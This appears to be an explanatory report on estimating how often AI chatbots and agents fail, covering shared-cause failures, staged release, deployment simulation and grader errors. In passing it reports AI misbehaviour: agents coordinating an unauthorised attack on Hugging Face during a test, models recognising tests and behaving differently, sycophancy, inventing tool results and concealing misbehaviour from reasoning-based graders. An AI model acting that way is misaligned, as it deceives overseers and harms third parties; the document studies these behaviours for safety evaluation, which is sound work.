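Some of these checks need little data. To find out how severe conversations are spread among users, a developer could link a year of sessions for each of 1,000 people who agreed to it. In the earlier example, about 94 of them would have at least one severe conversation if the cases were spread at random, but probably only one or none would if the same few people had all the cases. The recalculation for Simpson's paradox needs no new data if the developer has already recorded failures and traffic by topic.

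Splitting results into more groups can also mislead, because small groups produce extreme rates by chance. Suppose a model has a failure rate of 0.1% on every topic, and evaluators test it with 1,000 independent conversations on each of 100 topics. They should expect an average of one failure per topic, but there is about an 85% chance that at least one topic will show four or more, making its failure rate look at least four times the average. Evaluators should therefore choose the groups before they see the results, or retest the worst-looking groups with new conversations.

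## Failures with a shared cause across a deployment

Every user of the hypothetical chatbot depends on the same model, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and safeguards. A fault in any of these can cause failures for many people at once, even if they have nothing else in common.

Two versions of the chatbot can both fail on 1 in 10,000 responses in the long run but have very different numbers of failures in a given week. The steady version produces about 2,500 failures every week, with a standard deviation of 50 from chance alone. The defect-prone version produces no failures in 99 weeks out of 100, but in the other week a defect makes 1% of responses unsafe, which gives 250,000 failures. A team that can follow up 3,000 cases a week could follow up all the steady version's failures, but not those from the defect-prone version's bad week.

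It may take the developer a long time to find out which version it has. There is a 59% chance that the defect doesn't occur in the first 52 weeks, in which case the defect-prone version would look perfectly safe after 1.3 billion responses. By the rule of three, showing that the defect occurs in fewer than 1 week in 100 takes about 300 weeks without it, or nearly six years. More responses per week don't shorten this, because each week is only one trial of whether the defect occurs.

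### The beta factor

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event makes several components fail together. A flood, for example, can disable both a pump and its backup. The simplest model uses one number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause affecting all of them. Suppose each of two pumps fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on 1 in a million. If β is 10%, each pump still fails on 1 in 1,000, but a shared cause disables both on 1 in 10,000, about 100 times as often as if they failed independently.

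A defect rarely makes every response unsafe, so the model needs adapting for a chatbot. Let β be the share of long-run failures that come from the defect, q the probability that the defect occurs in a given week, and μ the expected number of failures a week. Ordinary failures then average (1 − β)μ a week, and a week with the defect brings βμ/q more. If failures are otherwise independent and rare, the weekly count has

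variance = μ + β²μ²(1 − q)/q.

The first term is the usual chance variation. The second is the variance of a quantity that equals βμ/q with probability q and zero otherwise. With μ = 2,500 and q = 1%, the results are:

| Share of failures from the defect (β) | Failures in an ordinary week | Failures in a week with the defect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,500 | – | 50 |
| 1% | 2,475 | 4,975 | 250 |
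| 10% | 2,250 | 27,250 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 1,250 | 126,250 | 12,400 |
| 100% | 0 | 250,000 | 24,900 |

Even if only 1% of failures have a shared cause, the standard deviation is five times as large as under independence. When β is 100%, the intraclass correlation between responses in the same week is only about 0.01, but a week contains 25 million responses, so the design effect is about 250,000.

A larger deployment doesn't average this variation out. With ten times as many users, the standard deviation would fall from 2% of the expected count to 0.6% if failures were independent, but would stay at about 100% if β were 10%. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a similar result for AI agents that share a model: adding more agents can't reduce the average harm in the worst cases below a certain level. Their paper is preliminary and its parameters are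 illustrative, so it supports the form of the argument but not any particular number.

Like leaks that come in bursts, a shared cause makes failure-free weeks more common. The chance of a failure-free week is roughly (1 − q) × e^(−(1−β)μ). With 2,500 expected failures, that chance is practically zero unless nearly all failures come from the defect. For the leaked recipe, with 0.25 expected leaks a week, the chance rises from 78% under independence to 87% if β is 50% and 99% if β is 100%. A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety when failures can share a cause.

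### Spreading users over several models

A company could try to limit the damage by dividing its users among several models. If four models with independent defects each served a quarter of the defect-prone chatbot's users, bad weeks would be about four times as common, but most would have only 62,500 failures. The standard deviation of weekly failures would fall by half.

Different models may still fail together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it, and that separately developed models may also share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were highly correlated across models, and more so when the models shared a provider or basic architecture or were similar in size. By contrast, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in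 financial markets, found that a shared provider didn't predict the correlations that mattered there. Two highly capable models from different companies were more alike than two weaker models from the same company.

These results differ on how much the provider matters, perhaps because the studies measured different kinds of error. Both are still evidence against assuming that models from different companies fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and checking whether that predicts joint failures.

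### Updates that reach everyone

An update can change a model's behaviour for all its users within a day or two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that caused ChatGPT to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began the release on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

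The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI published no failure rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't calculate how many additional unsafe responses the update caused.

Past updates provide little evidence about how often an update will be faulty. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the faulty update was among them, one failure in five gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 72% for the failure rate per update. The billions of messages ChatGPT handled that year don't narrow this interval.

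The shared cause can also lie outside the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. They lowered the quality of responses but weren't reported as safety failures. One fault, starting on 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after an unrelated change to how the system distributed traffic. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so the failures clustered among some users as well as in time.

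The same fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A single β can't describe a cause that affects some parts of a deployment much more than others, and reliability engineers have more detailed models for such cases.

### Users who copy and adapt

A harmful technique can spread even if nothing about the model changes. Suppose ten people each use a new jailbreak once on the first day, every use produces one unsafe response, and the number of uses doubles every day. The total is 1,270 unsafe responses after 7 days and 40,950 after 12. Blocking the jailbreak after 7 days instead of 12 would prevent 97% of the 40,950. A developer who reran the original safety test during this period would get the same result, because the model's risk on each query is unchanged and only the mix of queries is different.

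The failure rate can also depend on the size of the deployment. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance per week of discovering a new jailbreak, and 1% of all users then try it once and succeed. A trial with 10,000 users would average 0.01 discoveries a week, each leading to 100 failures, for an average of one failure a week. A deployment with 1 million users, 100 times as many, would average one discovery and 10,000 failures a week. Multiplying the trial's average by 100 would predict only 100 failures a week. There is also a 90% chance that nobody would discover a jailbreak during a ten-week trial.

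This example assumes that the same share of users copies a jailbreak in a large deployment as in a small one, which may be too pessimistic. But a larger deployment also gives attackers more reason to search for jailbreaks. Nagaraj and Lee show that the worst-case risk rises with the number of agents if the attacker's reward grows with that number and the cost of an attack doesn't.

Users can change a chatbot's failure rate without trying to exploit it. They may learn which questions it answers badly and stop asking them, which lowers the rate. Their ratings can also change the next version of the model. OpenAI had added a training signal to the faulty update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it acknowledges can favour more agreeable responses. The failure rate measured before release can therefore change during deployment.

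### Agents that influence one another

AI agents can fail together because they share a model or because they affect each other's behaviour. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the first problem monoculture and the second conformity. Only conformity requires some form of contact between the agents.

An incident in July 2026 probably involved both. During a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR also found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours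 before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

The 700 participants alone don't rule out independence, since 1,200 independent agents with a 58% chance each would produce about the same number. The timing is better evidence against independence, because participation became nearly universal once the attack was under way, and agents that found the board during this period joined very quickly. METR also found that agents joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers".

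Shared causes probably contributed too, because the agents ran on only a few models and many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The 1,200 agents were also a small part of the tens of thousands in the test, so 58% isn't the risk for an agent chosen at random. For estimating how often such attacks happen, the incident is one event with 700 participants rather than 700 separate failures.

In a simple model of contagion, each failing agent causes an average of R others to fail. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, including itself. With R = 0.9, 250 initial failures a week lead to an average total of 2,500. If the number of failures each agent causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of the weekly total is 500, ten times what it would be for 2,500 independent failures. If R is above 1, a single failure can spread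 to a large share of the agents.

Nagaraj and Lee find a similar threshold and show that separating agents into groups can help contain an outbreak. But if agents can also persuade each other, blocking the technical connections between them may not be enough. The agents in the July incident were supposed to be isolated, so a developer can't assume R is zero just because the design allows no contact.

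### What staged release and monitoring can detect

In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small share of users first and watches for problems. If the invented chatbot's developer starts with 1% of users, those users receive about 1,500 responses an hour. A defect that makes 1% of responses unsafe would cause about 15 failures an hour, instead of the usual one every seven hours. The developer could notice this within an hour and withdraw the update. Even after a day, the defect would have caused about 360 failures, compared with 180,000 if it reached everyone for five days.

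Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the failure rate rises by a fraction r, the expected number of extra failures reaches three standard deviations of the usual count once (3/r)² failures would normally have occurred. A doubling of the rate (r = 1) takes 2.5 days to reach this threshold with 1% of users and 36 minutes with all of them. A 20% rise takes nine weeks with 1% of users and 15 hours with all of them. A cautious release therefore protects well against large defects but takes longer than a full release to reveal small ones.

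These times are optimistic because they assume that someone grades every response immediately and correctly, and that the usual failure rate is constant, although real traffic changes from week to week. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy problem on Sunday, two days after completing the release. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Anthropic needed 30 days to deploy a fix for its misrouted requests.

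Both companies had tried changes on small groups first. In OpenAI's trial, users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers. Anthropic's evaluations missed its faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. A larger trial would not have solved these problems, because the measurements didn't capture the failures.

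Small trials can also miss contagion between agents. Suppose an update makes agents copy each other's unsafe actions, and an average of five others would copy a failing agent if all agents had the update. If only 1% have it and contacts are random, an average of 0.05 others copy a failing agent, so outbreaks die out quickly. The same update could cause a large outbreak after full release. To detect this risk, the developer would need to test a group of updated agents that interact mainly with each other.

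Monitoring is least useful when a single action does permanent harm. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring during operation cannot reduce the chance of such an event, and that only prevention can. Their proof assumes that review can't intercept the harmful action. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that can delete data before anyone checks its work, but less so for a chatbot whose responses pass through a filter before users see them. Because the same filter serves every user, a fault in it would be another shared cause of failures.

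## Matching test conditions to real use

Monitoring measures a failure rate only after users have received unsafe responses. To estimate the rate before release, evaluators need test inputs that resemble what users will send, in the same proportions and under the same conditions.

### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's "challenging prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues give GPT-5.4's failure rates both on these prompts and in real use:

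| Type of failure | Hard prompts | Real use, per 100,000 turns | Test rate ÷ real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

Dividing the test rates by a fixed number can't turn them into real rates, because the ratio between the two ranges from zero to 330. The categories also rank differently. GPT-5.4 failed about three times as often on harassment as on sexual content in the test, but it failed less often on harassment in real use.

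Choosing prompts by past failures also tends to favour new models. A prompt that an old model fails only 20% of the time may enter the set because that model happened to fail on it once. Attackers can also tailor prompts to a particular model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, and notes that the older models were therefore expected to score lower.

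### Reweighting by traffic share

If evaluators know how real traffic divides into types of query, or strata, they can correct the proportions. Let w_s be the share of traffic in stratum s, and r_s the model's failure rate there. Then

overall failure rate = Σ w_s × r_s.

Suppose the invented chatbot's evaluators have a test in which 60% of the prompts are harmful requests, and they know the failure rate for each type of query:

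| Type of query | Share of test | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 real responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 60% | 0.1% | 4% | 4 |
| Personal distress | 30% | 2% | 0.2% | 4 |
| Everything else | 10% | 97.9% | 0.002% | 2 |

The average failure rate over the test is 2.46%. Weighted by traffic, the average is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%, which is the chatbot's true rate. The test average is about 250 times too high, although every rate in the table is correct.

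In practice, the evaluators would have to estimate those rates, and the safest stratum would be the biggest problem, because a test that concentrates on dangerous topics provides very little evidence about the ordinary queries that make up most of a deployment's traffic. If the test had 1,000 prompts, only 100 would be ordinary queries, and even with no failures among them, the upper 95% bound for that stratum would be about 3%. Since ordinary queries are 97.9% of traffic, that bound would allow an overall failure rate nearly 300 times the true one.

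The formula can't give an estimate if a stratum was never tested. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's traffic consists of agent tasks and the test contains none. The sum then includes 0.01 times an unknown rate, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.01%. Analysts sometimes drop the missing stratum and rescale the other shares to add up to 100%, which assumes that agent tasks fail at the average rate of the other traffic. If agent tasks failed 1% of the time, the true number of failures would be twice the estimate.

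Reweighting also assumes that the test prompts within each stratum resemble the real queries there. OpenAI's harassment prompts don't resemble real queries, because earlier models failed on them. Even if OpenAI knew what share of its traffic touches on harassment, multiplying that share by the 21% failure rate would overstate how often the model fails in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

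A random sample of real conversations avoids the need for weights, because each type of query appears in it about as often as in the traffic. This is the idea behind deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues tested. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is called the prefix.
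2. Have the new model write the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, and record the share of responses that the grader flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

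The last step separates the method from most safety tests, whose results nobody can check because they make no prediction about use.

The study covered four deployments, with about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour it tracked, eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing search results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the results.

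Even that test was only partly a forecast. Williams and colleagues publicly registered predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April. The main results use the April predictions, which the team registered when the model was already in use but before any of them had looked at the real failure rates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

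The simulation did best at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Among the kinds of forbidden content with hard-prompt scores, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right in 84% of such cases.

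Three of the six misses by the hard prompts concern extremism, where every model scored 0.0%, so the test predicted no change. Without those cases, the simulation is right in 9 out of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 out of 10. If smaller changes are included, the simulation is right in 20 out of 27 and the hard prompts in 16. The simulation still does better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

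The forecast rates were also close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates was 0.91. The correlation is high partly because some failures are always about 100 times as common as others, which any sensible forecast would reflect. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2.

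Some of the individual forecasts, per 100,000 turns, show where the simulation helped and where it didn't:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
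| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row, where it forecast a threefold increase almost exactly. Its worst is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become about six times rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. At the invented chatbot's volume, the forecast would be 425 failures a week and the actual number would be 8,800.

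Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to comparing the methods with a statistical score. If a forecast gives a failure the probability p, and K of N real responses contain it, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N.

A lower score means the forecast made the real result less surprising. On this measure, the simulation did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score gives common failures the most weight, so underestimating false statements of fact by a factor of 2.5 worsened the simulation's score more than the 21-fold error did.

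The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that large changes matter most to a developer. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when rates change a lot and well when they don't. Nobody knows before release which failure rates will change a lot, so a developer who sees a large predicted change still has to decide whether to believe it.

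The simulation had a lower score than the hard prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of forbidden content (p = 0.047). To turn hard-prompt scores into real rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each kind of content to the results of three earlier models, which is very few points. For non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. The researchers also corrected an error in these estimates after seeing the real rates, so they don't treat the result as confirmed. The predictions registered before release did not beat either alternative at the usual 5% level.

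### Finding failures that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found the behaviour by running their automated search on a simulated deployment of that model, so OpenAI could have used the method to detect it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the failure was fairly common.

Researchers searched real GPT-5.4 conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculated that this rules out any new kind that occurs in more than about 0.003% of responses. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases on average, and the probability of fewer than 10 is 0.5%. Allowing for up to ten new kinds raises the chance of missing at least one to 5%. The calculation assumes that the search finds every behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and one successful example isn't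 enough to establish that. Even if the assumption holds, a new failure just below the threshold could occur about 700 times a week in the invented chatbot.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own recorded conversations. In that simulation the prefixes are right, so any difference from the real rate comes from the environment or from chance. The total error is then the product of two parts:

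forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate simulated on its own conversations) × (rate simulated on its own conversations ÷ real rate).

The first factor on the right is the error from the prefixes, and the second is the error from the environment. The two errors can cancel, so the forecast looks perfect if old prefixes double the estimate and an unrealistic environment halves it.

For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the real product, and they have since fixed that software. Developers can repair their own software, so this is better news than if the errors had come from what users ask, which developers can't control.

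Later figures suggest the repair helped. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave results that were off by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. Several of the errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI now also compares simulations of different models. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5, it had both models respond to the same prefixes in the same environment. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the ratio between them stays correct. The comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more forbidden sexual content and roughly 40% fewer harmful responses about mental health. No other change in forbidden content passed OpenAI's significance test, which was lenient enough that about one in ten unchanged rates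 would pass by chance. The distortion may also differ between models. For example, an environment where searches never fail would lower the measured failure rate of a model that invents results when a search fails, but would barely affect the rate of a model that doesn't.

### Rates that change from week to week

Real failure rates change over time, but deployment simulation, like every calculation with the invented chatbot, treats them as fixed. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each deployment and found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. A new model made the bigger difference only for the kinds whose rates varied most.

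Part of this variation comes from OpenAI, which changes the system prompt and other settings during a deployment. Some probably comes from users, as students return from holidays, news events prompt new questions, and people find new uses for a product.

A report of a failure rate should therefore give the date of measurement as well as the unit. If the chatbot's rate moved between 0.5 and 2 in 10,000 over a year, its weekly failures would range from 1,250 to 5,000 with the same model. A developer who compared the last week of an old model with the first week of a new one could easily mistake a seasonal change for an effect of the new model.

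The age of the prefixes matters for the same reason. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, but the real rates were for 12 to 26 March. Williams and colleagues chose a long period to cover more kinds of use, and now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

### When the model recognises a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, and this can change how they behave. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. It can bias results in either direction. A model may behave better if it expects to be graded, or more carelessly if it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

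A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly lower its measured failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of responses when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 5% of real conversations, its real failure rate is 0.095%. In a test that it recognises 99% of the time, the measured rate would be 0.001%, or about 1% of the real one. Adding more prompts of the same kind would reduce the random error in the measured rate but wouldn't bring it closer to the real one.

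Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real or as tests. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test material as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the mislabeled real conversations came from users trying out the model or seeking homework help.

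A model that can spot a test doesn't necessarily act on it, so the study also included a search of GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of responses in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real use. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to the rate in real ones.

Simulated agent tasks have been harder to disguise as real use. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be explained by chance. When every task in which either model mentioned a possible test was excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

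That check makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it noticed the test, but it can't rule out awareness that never appears in the reasoning. The same system card also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. The grader relied on that reasoning to identify misbehaviour, so some of Astra's apparent improvement could come from the grader missing more misbehaviour.

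### Simulating an agent's tools

Agent tasks are the hardest to replay because an agent acts on things outside the conversation. It may read files, run programs and send requests to network services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Months later, those files and services have changed. Running an unreleased model on the live versions would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

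Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model invent the tools' responses. Its first attempts were unconvincing. When a judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. They then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that an identical request could receive an identical response
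- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past requests to tools and the responses
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the figure rose to 49.5%. Misbehaviour rates in replayed GPT-5.4 tasks were also similar to those in the real ones.

This kind of realism depends on the judge. The researchers tuned the simulator over eight rounds against a judge based on GPT-5.4. In the two later system cards, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated continuations passed for real only 42% and 42.6% of the time. Comparing a forecast with what happened gives more useful evidence. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. OpenAI warns that results from its own staff don't directly measure safety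 for outside customers.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only developers have recent conversations with their own products. To see how well outsiders could do without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Averaged over three models, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models had the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

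Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When it was hidden from the grader, the average error for deception and similar behaviour was a factor of 3.1, up from 2.5, but the difference could be due to chance.

The averages hide a large gap between kinds of misbehaviour. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a similar comparison with five models. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work, as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Tasks that need tools are an almost untested stratum, and reweighting WildChat cannot supply the missing cases.

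Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, and the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This could mean that everyday lapses predict serious ones, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may instead depend largely on everyday lapses, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Using a different judge changed the ranking little, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

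### What replayed conversations leave out

The replay tests only one turn at a time. It can't show a new model's small concessions adding up over ten turns, because an older model wrote the nine earlier responses.

The traffic OpenAI excluded from the study is in effect an untested stratum. Its failure rates could be quite different from those of the traffic it included, especially for temporary chats, which people may well choose because the subject is sensitive.

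The forecasts can also leave out parts of the system that affect what users receive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that its estimates cover the model alone, without the other safeguards that may block a response. OpenAI therefore expected the real rates of forbidden content to be lower.

Sampling conversations is unlikely to catch very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can detect failures down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the invented chatbot would fail 125 times a week. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million, yet the chatbot would produce one about every four weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting the estimate to account for this. The methods for forecasting the riskiest queries address the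 same problem.

Some requests can't appear in old conversations because people will make them only once a model can fulfil them. When a developer adds a new tool, or a model becomes good enough to run a task for hours, users bring new kinds of work. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from a series of similar models and shouldn't be read as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do, which is when developers would most want a reliable forecast.

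### Who has checked the method

OpenAI developed deployment simulation, chose which kinds of misbehaviour to measure, supplied the grader and held the data. Its researchers took some precautions against favouring their own method. They registered their predictions publicly, reported that their main hypothesis had failed, and corrected two mistakes even though both corrections made the simulation look worse. But nobody outside the company can recalculate the real failure rates, and no independent group seems to have published a replication.

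The closest outside work, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), uses a different method. It describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations runs in under ten minutes, and these tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses them to find faults early rather than to predict how often failures will occur, and it still bases release decisions on results with real customers.

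Another developer could replicate the study with its own records by publishing forecasts before a release and the real rates a few weeks later. It would have to measure both the same way, which OpenAI has found difficult. OpenAI forecast harassment in 56 of every 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and in 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, yet its direct comparison of the two models showed no significant change in harassment. Most of the sixfold drop in the forecast must therefore come from changes in the measurement or the traffic. OpenAI had altered the simulation so much in those months that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against the real rates.

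## Grader errors when failures are rare

A measured failure rate is only as accurate as the grader's labels, even if test conditions match real use. A grader's sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that it flags. When failures are rare, the false-positive rate usually matters more, because nearly all responses are safe.

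### More false alarms than failures

Suppose the invented chatbot's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In one week, it would produce these flags:

| | Responses | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2,500 | 2,250 |
| Safe | 24,997,500 | About 25,000 |
| Total | 25 million | About 27,250 |

The measured failure rate is 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of flagged responses are real failures. Perfect sensitivity would raise the measured rate slightly, to 0.11%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would lower the measured rate to 0.019%, still almost twice the true rate. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) estimate how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the site's rules. They tune their grader to minimise false positives while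 keeping its sensitivity acceptable.

A note to OpenAI's October 2025 figures describes the same problem as a trade-off between precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, another name for sensitivity. OpenAI has to tolerate some false positives to achieve useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The note gives no precision or recall for OpenAI's system, so readers can't tell how much false positives affect the figures.

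*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes false alarms from the graders at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The company uses 21 graders, each checking for one kind of failure. On 2,482 artificial test cases, they produced 4,002 flags, only 24 of which marked real failures. The team then changed some of the grading models and rewrote most of the instructions so that graders would fail only clear cases. It also ran many of the graders up to five times per case and counted a failure only if every run flagged it.

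The number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 were correct. The false-positive rate fell from about 7.6% to 0.09% of verdicts, but about half the flags were still false. The improvement may be smaller on new cases, because the team tuned the graders on the same cases used to measure it. The team also checked the two sets of flags differently, the first partly with fixed rules and the second entirely by hand.

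Requiring every run to agree can hide real failures. If a grader flags an unsafe response 80% of the time, five independent runs will all flag it only 33% of the time. To guard against this, Rohlfs and colleagues tested the new graders on 570 artificial examples of obvious failures, and the graders flagged them all. But some graders were tested on only 12 examples, which leaves a 95% lower limit of 73.5% on their sensitivity. Flagging obvious failures is also weak evidence that a grader will flag borderline ones.

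### Correcting the measured rate

If evaluators know both error rates, they can correct for them. Let p be the true failure rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and m the measured rate. Flags come from unsafe responses that the grader catches and safe ones that it mislabels, so

m = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Subtracting f from both sides gives m − f = (s − f) × p, and therefore

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

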